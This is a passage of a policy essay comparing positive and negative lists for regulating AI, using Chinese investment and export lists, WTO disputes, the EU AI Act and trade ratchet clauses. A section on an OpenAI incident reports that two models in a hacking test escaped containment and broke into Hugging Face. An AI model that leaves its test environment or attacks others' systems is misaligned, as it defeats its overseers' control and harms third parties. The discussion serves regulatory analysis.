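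Whether an unlisted activity was allowed therefore depended more on the approval procedure than on the catalogue. The same could happen under an AI law that listed a few forbidden uses but also required a licence for every model.

### From one zone to the whole country

In September 2013 the government opened a free-trade zone covering about 29 square kilometres of Shanghai, and the national legislature suspended the approval requirements there for three years. The city published a negative list of 190 restrictions on foreign investors. A company whose business was not on the list only had to file a record. Three more zones adopted the system in 2015, and in October 2016 filing replaced approval for unlisted investments across the country. The Foreign Investment Law, in force since 1 January 2020, made the negative list permanent and promised foreign investors the same treatment as Chinese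 investors in anything not on the list.

Xinhua's *China further shortens market access negative list to boost business vitality* (2025) describes a second negative list, for market access, that applies to both Chinese and foreign companies. The government tried it in four provinces and cities before adopting it nationwide in 2018. According to UNCTAD's *China* (2025), only six of the 106 entries in the latest edition are prohibitions. The other 100 are activities that need government approval, so the list consists mostly of licensing requirements. Any company may enter a field that is not on the list, and local governments and ministries may not write their own negative lists for market access, according to the Pudong government's *Negative list updated to further ease market access* (2025).

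The table gives the number of entries in each official edition. A dash means that the government published no new edition that year.

| Year | Foreign investment, nationwide | Foreign investment, free-trade zones | Market access, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | 190 (Shanghai) | – |
| 2014 | – | 139 (Shanghai) | – |
| 2015 | – | 122 | – |
| 2016 | – | – | 328 (trial) |
| 2017 | 63 | 95 | – |
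| 2018 | 48 | 45 | 151 |
| 2019 | 40 | 37 | 131 |
| 2020 | 33 | 30 | 123 |
| 2021 | 31 | 27 | – |
| 2022 | – | – | 117 |
| 2024 | 29 | – | – |
| 2025 | – | – | 106 |

The 2024 edition lifted the last limits on foreign investment in manufacturing, as Global Law Experts note. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised further cuts to the list by 2030. The commission named telecommunications, the internet, education, culture and healthcare as areas for wider access, according to MLex's *China to further cut foreign investment negative list in 2026-2030 plan* (2026).

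### Why a shorter list need not mean more freedom

Shanghai cut 51 entries from its list in 2014, but by the zone's own account only 14 disappeared because the city had opened a field to foreigners. Another 14 were restrictions that also applied to Chinese companies, so they remained in other laws. The other 23 were removed by merging or reclassifying entries. The city also loosened 19 entries without deleting them, which did not change the total.

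The 2025 market-access list is similar. It has 9% fewer entries than the 2022 edition, but Lexis China reports that the nationwide measures under those entries fell only 3.5%, from 486 to 469. Local measures fell more sharply, from 36 to 20. The shorter list also added approval requirements, including for civil drones and non-commercial internet information services, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. Asia Business Daily's *China Reduces 'Negative List' by 11 Items, Lowers Barriers for Foreign Investment* reports that e-cigarettes were also new to the list.

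Other licensing requirements also remain. One of the manufacturing limits China lifted in 2024 had required Chinese control of companies that print books and newspapers. A foreigner may now own such a company outright, but it still needs a printing licence, and foreigners still may not invest in book publishing.

### What happened to investment

Counting the entries reveals little, so economists have looked at what companies did. In 2015 Tan Na, Zhou Xianbo and Lin Jianhao used data from other provinces to estimate how Shanghai would have grown without its zone. They found that in the zone's first year, the city's industrial output and foreign trade grew faster than this estimate. But Shanghai introduced the negative list together with simpler customs procedures and looser financial rules, so the study cannot separate their effects. Some of the growth may also have come from companies that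 moved to Shanghai from elsewhere in China.

Yi Lu, Zhigang Tao and Lianming Zhu (2017) studied China's earlier loosening of its catalogue in 2002, after it joined the World Trade Organization. They compared industries that the government opened further with industries whose status stayed the same, before and after the revision. Foreign investment rose more in the newly opened industries, and Chinese companies in those industries became less productive as a result. The design is stronger than a comparison of one city with its neighbours, although the government did not choose the industries at random. Companies needed case-by-case approval before and after 2002, so the study isolates the effect of removing restrictions and does not measure the effect of changing the default.

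In the first 11 months of 2025, soon after China removed the last two manufacturing entries from its negative list, foreign investment fell 7.5% from a year earlier, but the number of new foreign-invested companies rose 16.9%, according to Jiemian's *China expands foreign investment incentives, revised catalogue to take effect in 2026*. Trade disputes and slower growth in China could easily have affected these totals more than the two deletions did.

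These studies measured output, trade and productivity, but did not measure how much the newly permitted activity harmed the public. An AI regulator considering whether to permit unlisted uses would also want to know that.

### Security review and the Manus case

An investment on neither list can still fail a national security review. Rules in force since January 2021 let officials examine foreign investments that may affect national security, and Dechert describes this power as broad, covering both direct and indirect investment. The power works as a catch-all clause, but its test is much vaguer than the weapons-related tests in export law.

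The first prohibition the authorities made public concerned Manus, a company that makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision). Manus developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the deal, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.

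On 27 April the review office prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Cheng (2026), in *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus project*, reports no reason beyond "relevant laws and regulations". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* that by August Manus was independent of Meta again and planned to delete some users' data.

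China's planning agency said in May that the country had never barred its technology companies from taking foreign investment, according to MLex's *China denies plans to restrict US investment in AI startups* (2026). This is a fair description of the lists, since the foreign-investment list has no entry for AI agents, but Meta could not have learned from it that officials would undo its purchase. Anthropic's defenders made the same complaint about the American order of June 2026.

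Only one prohibition has been disclosed in more than five years, which suggests that officials seldom block a deal outright. It is unknown how many deals investors quietly changed or dropped during a review, or never proposed.

### The AI export controls of October 2026

China also uses a negative list for technology exports. Hogan Lovells explain that a company may freely export technology that is not on the list and only has to file the contract. It needs a licence for "restricted" technology and may not export "prohibited" technology. The government added AI to the restricted part in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump issued an executive order against TikTok. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, one new entry was technology that uses data analysis to push personalised information to users, which is what TikTok does.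 Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023) records that officials shortened this list too, deleting 34 entries and adding four in December 2023, which left 134.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 are in AI and the others are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. The plan would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

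The ban covers some of the AI technologies, including AI that generates malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it also covers the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Most AI technology would stay off the list and remain free to export.

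The entries that require a licence mostly describe what a model is. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three tests for the core technology of a large model, any one of which is enough:

- training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the FRONTIER Act
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

A model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would need a licence whatever its size. Two other tests cover agents, one for technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps and one for technology that can choose among at least 200 outside tools. Both tests also set minimum accuracy scores.

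The ranking test catches powerful models that are too small to meet the other two tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but counts as a top-ten model by 荣's account. A model drops off the list once enough rivals overtake it, which suits a government protecting a technological lead. This would suit a safety regulator much less well, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous after it leaves the top ten.

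### Exemptions and registration

The controls would not cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro anyway, because its developer has published the weights and the proposal exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies that want to release new technology as open source would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied. The same procedure would apply to companies that install a restricted model on their own cloud servers abroad or use foreign resources for joint research.

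Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces without an export licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise distinguishes this access from deploying overseas a model that contains restricted technology, which the controls would cover. The ministry's test is whether technology moves out of China, so a foreign employer could pay a Chinese company to identify a whistleblower's writing and the export rules would not apply.

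These exemptions are hard to justify if the aim is to prevent misuse, one of the ministry's stated reasons. A company cannot take back published weights, yet under the exemptions it could publish a model more easily than install an unpublished one on a single foreign customer's computers. The exemptions make more sense as industrial policy. Chinese developers gain foreign users by publishing models, while the government keeps a say over sales of the underlying technology and of the companies that own it.

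The ministries did not wait for the final list. Since 16 October exporters have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. The duty in the notice from 商务部 applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad
- licenses it for use abroad
- comes under the ownership or control of a foreigner
- receives notice from the ministry that it must register for some other reason

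The third trigger would cover a sale like Manus's, and 荣 thinks that case did much to push the new rules forward. If so, officials used their open-ended power first and wrote the list entries afterwards. The last trigger gives them another open-ended power.

Registration requires details of the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which reported within a week that both companies had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". If registration gives a company rights, it is more like an approval than its name suggests, as is China's registration of chatbots.

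The ministry defended the list as "precise and limited" in an interview published by 央视新闻 as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It said that most entries had specific technical thresholds, that it had consulted leading companies in advance, and that it would remove technologies as they became outdated.

### Classifying a business and classifying a model

The investment lists work only if officials can tell what a company does. Chinese companies register their lines of business, and an investor who plans to open a hospital knows that in advance, so officials can check whether hospitals are on the list. The company whose model identifies anonymous authors would have registered as a software business, which would not have warned officials that the model could expose whistleblowers. The export controls mostly avoided this problem by listing size, training data and measured performance,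 but those thresholds would not have revealed what the model could do either.

Chinese officials also had far more experience than AI regulators have now. By 2013 they had been approving foreign investments one at a time for more than three decades, so they had seen what foreign-owned factories and shops did before they stopped requiring applications. This gives some support to licensing AI case by case at first and moving to a negative list later. However, the move took China a generation, and knowledge about AI models goes out of date much faster than knowledge about factories.

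Shanghai's zone let the government try the new default in a small area first. An AI regulator could copy this by permitting unlisted uses for a limited group of customers, as long as the model ran on its developer's own computers. If the developer published the weights, the regulator could no longer limit the trial to those customers.

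## What happens to capabilities that no list foresaw

Officials who license general-purpose models will keep meeting abilities nobody has seen before, unlike the Chinese officials who approved foreign factories and shops. But a court may decide that an old entry on the list already covers a new ability, as happened in two disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

### Online betting in an American schedule

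In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country that licensed many betting websites, complained to the WTO about American gambling laws, arguing that they effectively banned internet gambling (Irwin and Weiler 2008). In its GATS schedule, the United States had promised not to limit the foreign supply of "other recreational services (except sporting)". The schedule did not mention gambling, and American negotiators had settled it by December 1993, before the first online casino opened.

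The United States argued that gambling was a sporting service and therefore fell under the exception. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against it in April 2005. The judges found the words alone ambiguous, so they looked at the list of service sectors the negotiators had worked from, which matched each sector to a code in a 1991 United Nations classification. In that classification, "gambling and betting services" come under "other recreational services", while sporting services include promoting matches and running stadiums.

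American negotiators had copied the wording of the list but left out the codes. The judges decided that other governments would still have expected the entry to cover the same services. The Americans had confirmed this in a note in several drafts of the schedule. Eight other schedules, including the European one, had excluded gambling by name, so the United States could have kept its freedom to ban it by adding a word or two to the exception.

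The WTO panel that first heard the gambling case ruled that a commitment on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including mail, telephone and the internet, unless the country's schedule limits it. The United States had thus opened its market to an industry that did not exist when it made the commitment. It defended its ban on online gambling as a protection of public morals, but could not show that it was equally strict with American firms that took remote bets on horse races. It later withdrew the commitment.

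Irwin and Weiler agree with the Appellate Body that a total ban breaks a promise of market access, but describe the Body's method as "suffering from a textual fetish and a policy phobia". The same criticism could apply to a court reading an AI list, because a service's classification identifies its type but not how dangerous it is. The UN code puts a betting shop and a betting website in the same category, although only the website lets someone gamble at home all night.

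### Downloaded music in a Chinese schedule

When China joined the WTO in December 2001, it made a commitment on "sound recording distribution services". It later restricted foreign-owned companies from distributing music online, and the United States complained. *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) reports that the United States read the commitment as covering recorded sound in any form, while China read it as covering only physical products such as CDs. China also argued that online music had become a business only after China joined the WTO.

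The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for the United States in December 2009. It found the words in China's entry "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". It reasoned that if meanings were fixed at signature, two governments with identical entries would have different obligations depending on when they joined. It made no difference that China now called the business "network music services". The Appellate Body cited an International Court of Justice ruling from earlier that year on an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The court had read the word "comercio" (commerce) to include trade in services, even if the signatories had meant only goods.

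China also asked the judges to resolve any doubt in favour of the government that had made the promise. They replied that no doubt remained, and that the question was what all the members had intended together rather than what China alone had intended.

The panel had found that companies were already selling music online before China's commitments took effect, so Chinese negotiators could have known about it. The Appellate Body did not rely on this finding, but the case still does not show how far judges would stretch an entry to cover something no negotiator could have imagined.

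### How an AI list might stretch

In both cases the service was old and only the delivery was new. People had bet and listened to music long before they did so online. Many uses of AI are similar. If a positive list permitted proofreading, the reasoning in these cases would also cover proofreading by a model.

It might also cover the model that identifies anonymous authors. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied who had written 12 disputed *Federalist Papers*, essays published in support of the American constitution, by comparing how often the possible writers used common words. A developer could argue that author identification is an established form of text analysis. But Mosteller and Wallace needed years of work, while an employer with the model could check every member of staff in an afternoon. Judges who asked only what kind of service this was would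 have no reason to consider the difference in speed.

Courts often read prohibitions narrowly when the penalties are severe, to give people fair warning. Judges would therefore probably be more willing to read a positive list broadly, which permits more AI uses, than to read a negative list broadly, which forbids more.

Either way, a company that launched a new AI service relying on a broad reading might not learn for years whether it had been breaking the law. The Appellate Body interpreted the American entry ten years after it took effect, and the Chinese entry after eight.

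### Clauses about new services

Some negotiators have preferred to deal with unforeseen services in the text of the agreement. Roughly 30 governments promised to admit new financial services by adopting an optional set of rules, the Understanding on Commitments in Financial Services. Adlung and Mamdouh point out that governments in the extended financial talks of the 1990s mostly promised to keep what they already allowed. A promise to admit new services was bolder, because nobody knew what it would cover.

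The drafters made the promise safer in three ways. A service counts as new only if firms already supply it in another member's territory, so no government has to be the first to allow it. Only foreign firms established in the country benefit, so the country's own supervisors can inspect them. And a separate GATS rule still lets governments restrict a service for prudential reasons, such as protecting depositors. NAFTA's version is closer to licensing. A government may require authorisation for a new financial service, but it must decide within a reasonable time and may refuse only for prudential reasons.

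An AI law could copy much of this. It might require officials to permit a new use that a trusted foreign regulator already allows, if the model runs on a licensed developer's own computers and the officials find no safety reason to refuse. Historians could then use author identification once another country had allowed it. But every country would have a reason to let others go first, and a few years without trouble abroad might prove little. Banks had sold complex mortgage securities for years before they helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

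Canada and the EU used a negative list in their trade agreement but chose the opposite default for new services. Market access, national treatment and some other promises on cross-border services do not apply to a new service that has no place in the UN's 1991 classification. Each side must, if possible, warn the other before restricting such a service, and either can demand negotiations about bringing it into the agreement. An older service does not count as new just because it once lacked the technology to cross borders, which matches the ruling on Chinese music.

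The clause may give governments less freedom than they expect. As the WTO's judges noted in the gambling case, the UN classification is exhaustive, so every service has a place in it. It includes leftover categories such as "other recreational services n.e.c." (not elsewhere classified), and a good lawyer could probably fit almost any AI service into one of them. An AI law meant to treat unlisted uses cautiously would have the same problem if its list included an entry for "other text services".

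### Rewriting the AI Act for models without a purpose

The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by the purpose their providers intended, so its list did not cover models offered for no particular purpose. EU legislators encountered this unforeseen technology while the list was still a draft.

National governments first proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act. Under a November 2021 draft from Slovenia, which chaired their talks, a company would not have come under the Act just by offering such a system. The duties would instead have fallen on a firm that gave the system a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants. But that firm might have been a small business with no way to inspect the model or the data behind it.

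By December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT, the governments had almost reversed their position. They now wanted high-risk requirements to apply to any general-purpose system that might be used for a listed high-risk purpose, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. A provider, such as a chatbot's maker, would be exempt if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions and did so in good faith.

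The European Parliament proposed a third approach in June 2023. It wanted developers of "foundation models" (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before release, regardless of how customers planned to use the models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected, arguing that the Act should regulate uses and not the underlying technology, and asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The December compromise gave developers of all general-purpose models some duties, and heavier ones if their models posed systemic risk.

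Legislators also kept part of Slovenia's idea. Under the final Act, a customer who repurposes a general-purpose system for a listed high-risk use takes on a provider's legal duties. An employer that repurposed a chatbot to monitor its workers could take on these duties, but only because worker monitoring is on the list. The rule does not cover customers who find an unlisted use.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, more than four years after the Act was proposed. Legislators were also lucky that ChatGPT appeared before they passed the Act. If they had passed it a year before ChatGPT, they would have had to amend a law that companies were already preparing to follow.

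### The OpenAI break-in

American lawmakers faced a different surprise in July 2026, when two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped from a closed research environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Politico (2026). OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths".

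OpenAI had therefore foreseen the ability but failed to prevent the models from using it on another company's computers during a test. A list of forbidden uses written for customers would not have helped, because no customer was involved. A licence for release would not have helped either, because at least one of the models was still unreleased. Only a rule that applied during development, such as the development licence Anderljung and colleagues considered, would have covered the test.

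The FRONTIER Act reached the House within days of the break-in. The attack resembled one of the dangers the bill lists, an unsupervised cyberattack, but the bill counts only risks above its thresholds for casualties or damage. The bill would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control. Its sponsors had left it largely to developers and their evaluators to decide how to contain a model during tests.

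Suhas Subramanyam wanted his containment provision to change this. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he said at an event in August that containment was "assumed in the bill" and that he wanted explicit guidelines. He had already joined other lawmakers in asking OpenAI for more information about the breach. At the same event, Ian Reynolds, who manages public policy at Hugging Face, asked for standard rules on disclosing such incidents.

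Subramanyam's amendment would respond to the last accident, but it could also help with an unforeseen ability. A secure test environment keeps a model away from other people's computers whatever the model can do, so officials don't need to list its abilities first. But it protects the public only until the model is released.

The bill's wording creates another gap. The July text before the US House of Representatives requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material", so an ability that no reasonable developer would expect falls outside the definition until somebody discovers it. The developer also chooses the thresholds for deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability, and has to review its safety plan only once a year. A "substantial modification" to a model means a change in how the company deploys it, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights. If a customer discovers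 something that the model could always do, that does not count. The largest developers' outside evaluators would still have to report a discovery that undermined an earlier favourable finding, but smaller developers would not have such evaluators.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a response that depends less on foresight. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require a way to shut down the most powerful models. In some emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing. According to Roll Call, a federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered, so officials could respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for Congress. But a shutdown works only on copies that the company controls, so switching off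 OpenAI's machines would not have stopped any copies the two models had made of themselves on computers elsewhere.

Existing law may also apply to conduct that no AI list names. On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's law on unauthorised access to computers. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group is asking for a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, not for damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. The California law generally requires the intruder to have acted knowingly, and OpenAI's staff told the models to attack but presumably expected them to stay inside the test.

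Senator Josh Hawley suggested a simpler rule at a hearing the next day: "if you break it, you pay for it". This would give developers a reason to guard against dangers that no official has listed. It would work less well for a disaster that cost more than the developer could pay.

Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about AI "going rogue" is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. OpenAI's account of the episode partly supports this view, since the models were doing roughly what its staff had told them to do, but in the wrong place. Still, a company that cannot keep a model inside a test endangers others, whether or not anyone calls the model rogue.

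### The cost of waiting under each list

A simple calculation shows what the choice of default depends on. Suppose that people find *n* new uses for AI each year and that a share *q* of them is harmful. Each harmful use does damage *h* per month, and each harmless use brings a benefit *b* per month. Under a negative list, harmful uses continue for the *dN* months that officials take to ban them. Under a positive list, the public goes without harmless uses for the *dP* months that officials take to approve them. These are the listing delays. The cost of a year's new uses is then

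*negative list = n × q × h × dN*

*positive list = n × (1 − q) × b × dP*

In an illustrative case, 100 new uses appear, 10 of them harmful, and each harmless use is worth $2 million a month. An approval takes six months and a ban takes 11. A positive list delays the 90 harmless uses until they are approved, which costs 90 × 2 × 6, or $1,080 million. A negative list allows the 10 harmful uses until they are banned, which costs 10 × *h* × 11, or 110*h* million dollars, where *h* is the average monthly damage from a harmful use in millions of dollars. The positive list is cheaper only if that damage exceeds about $9.8 million a month, nearly five times the value of a harmless use.

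The break-even point moves a long way when one number changes:

| Change to the example | Break-even harm per month |
|---|---|
| None | $9.8 million |
| 1% of new uses are harmful | $108 million |
| 30% of new uses are harmful | $2.5 million |
| Officials approve a use in one month | $1.6 million |
| Officials ban a use in three months | $36 million |

Two people can thus agree about how much damage a bad use does and still want different lists, because one thinks bad uses are rare and the other doesn't. The speed of the regulator's procedures matters just as much. A negative list is safer when the regulator can suspend a use quickly, and faster approvals reduce how long a positive list delays good uses.

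The number of new uses cancels out of the comparison only if the delays stay the same. Officials have to examine all 100 uses under the positive list but ban only ten under the negative list. If inventions come faster than the staff can handle, the queue for approvals will probably grow before the queue for bans.

The calculation also assumes that every use eventually gets the right decision, but nobody may apply for approval of a harmless use that earns no money. If a fifth of harmless uses never get an application, and we count their lost benefits over five years, the average wait for a harmless use rises from six months to 16.8, and the break-even harm rises to about $27 million. Officials may also never learn of a harmful use, particularly if its victims don't know what happened to them, as with the whistleblower. If a fifth of harmful uses escape a ban for five years while approvals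 still take six months, the break-even harm falls to about $5.2 million.

New uses also tend to start small. If damage and benefits begin at zero and grow steadily, the loss from a delay rises with the square of its length, so an 11-month delay becomes much worse than a six-month one. The positive list then causes the smaller loss once damage grows about 2.7 times as fast as benefits, compared with a ratio of 4.9 in the original example.

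### When the harm comes at once

In the formula, damage accumulates month by month, so officials can always reduce it by acting sooner. That is a reasonable assumption for a service that gives bad financial advice, but not for an ability that lets someone release a pathogen, because most of the damage may follow from a single use on the first day. Cutting the delay from 11 months to one would then prevent almost none of that damage.

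For such harms, the cost of a negative list depends on the chance of a disaster and the size of the loss, and hardly at all on the delay. In the example, the positive list costs $1,080 million for each year's new uses. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the two lists cost the same when those uses have a 1.08% chance of causing one. At a 0.1% chance, the negative list costs about a tenth as much as the positive list, and at 10% it costs about nine times as much. Experts whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 could therefore use this calculation and reach opposite answers.

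A ban does not stop people from using weights that a developer has already published, so the true delay could be many years. If the harmful uses in the first example continued for five years whatever officials did, the break-even harm would fall from $9.8 million to $1.8 million a month. If a disaster were large enough to end civilisation, no later benefits could make up for it, so comparing yearly averages would make little sense.

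A positive list might not prevent the disaster, because someone who wants to release a pathogen won't apply for approval first. A positive list of uses helps only if it makes the developer test for the ability, or keep the model on its own computers, before that person gets access.

### Listing abilities instead of uses

A ban on an ability applies whether or not anyone uses it, so one entry can cover uses the drafters never thought of. If an entry on finding and exploiting software flaws had applied before release, it would have covered OpenAI's models during the test without anyone having to predict an attack on Hugging Face.

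But the same ability usually also has good uses. One such ability led to the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models. Roll Call reports that, according to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method let people use the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them, a skill software companies need to repair their products. The Commerce Department lifted the order later that month.

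Banning an ability removes its good uses along with the bad. Suppose an ability has one harmful use and nine harmless uses worth $2 million a month each. Banning it loses $18 million a month, so the ban is worthwhile only if the harmful use would do more damage than that. This threshold is nearly twice the break-even point for choosing between a list of forbidden uses and a list of permitted ones. The loss also lasts as long as the ban, whereas with a list of permitted uses it ends when officials approve the harmless ones.

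Legislators can reduce this loss by attaching conditions to an ability instead of banning it. If a model can find software flaws, they could require its developer to keep the model on the developer's own computers and check who its customers are. If a model can identify authors, they could require the developer to refuse searches that compare a text with employees' writing. Historians could still use the model, but an employer might evade the restriction by disguising the source of its writing samples.

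Officials would also need a reliable test. A model that identifies who wrote 90 out of 100 anonymous texts clearly has the ability, but one that identifies none may still have it. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, and a customer with a better method could succeed after release.

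## Whether a list can be tightened again after it has been loosened

If customers find a dangerous use for a model after its release, officials may want to forbid something they had allowed. Under an ordinary law, the legislature can usually tighten the list later. In trade agreements, governments often give up this freedom because foreign firms invest more readily in a market that will stay open.

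### Standstill and ratchet clauses

Suppose a country lets foreigners own up to 49% of a telephone company when it signs a trade agreement, and three years later its parliament raises the cap to 60%. If the agreement has only a standstill clause, a later government can return to 49% but cannot go lower. If the agreement also has a ratchet clause, the country can no longer lower the cap below 60% for firms from its treaty partners, a commitment the parliament may not have realised it was making.

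Under NAFTA, a government may amend a restriction listed in Annex I only if the amendment leaves the restriction no further from NAFTA's rules than it was "immediately before the amendment". This wording creates a ratchet, because a government that loosens a restriction cannot later tighten it again. If the clause had said "when this agreement took effect", it would have been a standstill, which would let governments tighten a loosened restriction back to its original level. The clause does not apply to Annex II, where governments kept the right to add restrictions.

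Ratchet clauses usually accompany negative lists. One reason is that Annex I of a negative-list agreement names the laws a government wants to keep, so arbitrators can compare each law before and after an amendment. A GATS schedule records only the minimum access a government promises, so the government can raise a cap above that level and later lower it back without breaking its commitment.

Adlung and Mamdouh argue that drafters could add a standstill or a ratchet clause to a positive list. The optional GATS rules on financial services include a standstill, and Korea wrote one into its own schedule, based on its limits as of 31 August 1997. But when Adlung and Mamdouh wrote in 2013, no GATS schedule contained a ratchet clause, so positive and negative lists differed in practice.

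The idea that a loosened restriction cannot be tightened again is older than either kind of services list. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods, let its first members keep existing laws that conflicted with some of its rules. One was an American law that denied full copyright protection to many English-language books by American authors if they were printed abroad. In 1976 Congress set the law to expire in 1982, but in 1982 it extended the law for four years. A GATT panel ruled in 1984 that the extension broke the treaty. By setting an expiry date, the United States had moved closer to GATT's rules, and it could not move back. Adlung and Mamdouh cite this ruling as confirmation that the original GATT worked as both a standstill and a ratchet.

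### Canada's research guidelines for oil companies

Officials can face a similar problem without amending a law. NAFTA barred governments from making investors buy local goods or services. Canada entered a reservation for its 1987 law on offshore oil in Newfoundland. The law makes oil companies pay for research and training in the province but does not set an amount. A public board approved each project's plan for this spending. In November 2004 the board issued guidelines that required companies to spend a certain percentage of their revenue, and it applied them to two projects whose plans it had already approved.

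Two American investors, Mobil and Murphy Oil, claimed C$66 million. According to the summary of the tribunal's 2012 decision in Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*, the reservation covered the 1987 law and any later measure that was adopted under its authority and "consistent with" it. Two of the three arbitrators held that the guidelines also had to be consistent with the plans the board had approved earlier, and that they were not, so Canada lost the protection of its reservation. It had to pay about C$17.3 million plus interest for the years up to 2012, and an Ontario court refused to set the award aside.

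In *Partial Dissenting Opinion*, the third arbitrator, Philippe Sands, objected that his colleagues had in effect applied the ratchet to new rules made under a listed law, which the drafters had left out of it. NAFTA barred amendments that made a listed law more restrictive, but a new rule made under that law only had to be authorized by it and consistent with it. All three arbitrators agreed that the guidelines were consistent with the 1987 law. Sands wrote that, on the majority's reading, each new rule "lowers the ceiling" for the next one. His example was the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the United States had listed in the same annex. On that reading, every new nuclear rule would have to be consistent with all the earlier rules for the same activity.

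Sands's reading fits the text better, and he noted that none of the three NAFTA governments had supported the majority's reading. But the investors had a fair complaint, since the board had approved their plans and then demanded more.

AI regulators rely heavily on guidance of this kind. Suppose a country's AI law requires developers to pay local evaluators to test their models, and the country protects that law with a reservation like Canada's. If its regulator first accepted one test a year and later demanded one a month, foreign developers could bring a similar claim. Officials who feared such claims would be reluctant to start with light requirements and tighten them as they learned more.

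Canada could tighten its rules, but it had to pay for doing so. The ruling did not make Canada withdraw the guidelines, and the board continued to apply them. Mobil brought a second claim for damages that could have run until the projects end in 2047. The two sides settled in February 2020, according to Global Affairs Canada.

### The American attempt to withdraw a promise

Under Article XXI of GATS, a government that wants to take back a commitment must notify the other members and negotiate with any that expect to lose trade. It compensates them with new commitments in other sectors. According to a European Parliament summary, these should aim to leave the government's schedule of commitments as a whole no less favourable to trade than before. A dissatisfied member can ask for arbitration.

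The United States started this procedure in May 2007, after losing the case over online betting. By December it had reached a deal with Canada, the EU and Japan. *Statement on Internet Gambling* (2007), from USTR, the office that negotiates American trade agreements, says the three received commitments on warehousing, technical testing, private research and development, and postal services for letters going abroad. The United States promised to "maintain" open markets in these services, so it was mostly guaranteeing access that foreign firms already had.

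Antigua did not settle. *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, published by the American Society of International Law, reports that Antigua had asked the WTO for the right to impose sanctions worth $3.443 billion a year, based on a consultant's estimate of its lost gambling revenue. The arbitrator allowed $21 million a year. Antigua could collect it by suspending protection for American intellectual property, such as copyrights, but had not done so by late 2023. In a 2017 statement published by IP-Watch, Antigua's delegation put the country's losses at more than $200 million, roughly ten years of sanctions at the arbitrator's rate, and said the American offer "did not amount to $2 million".

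The United States had still not completed its withdrawal in December 2023. It told the WTO that Antigua was the only member blocking it, according to Antigua News Room's *U.S.: Antigua and Barbuda has made resolving WTO gambling dispute difficult*. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* lists the case as "Pending". The dispute was still in the news in August 2026, when Wilkinson (2026) wrote about the American refusal to pay in *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*.

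Because of the commitment, the United States had to make some promises in other sectors and faced two decades of complaints, but it did not open its market to Antigua's betting sites. A small country that depended on American customers would have found a ruling much harder to ignore.

### Whether a government can take back a public service

Critics of trade agreements worry most about public services. *Trade and services*, by the British campaign group Trade Justice Movement, argues that standstill and ratchet clauses often make change "one-way". If one government opens an industry to foreign companies, a later one will find it difficult to renationalise it or regulate it more strictly.

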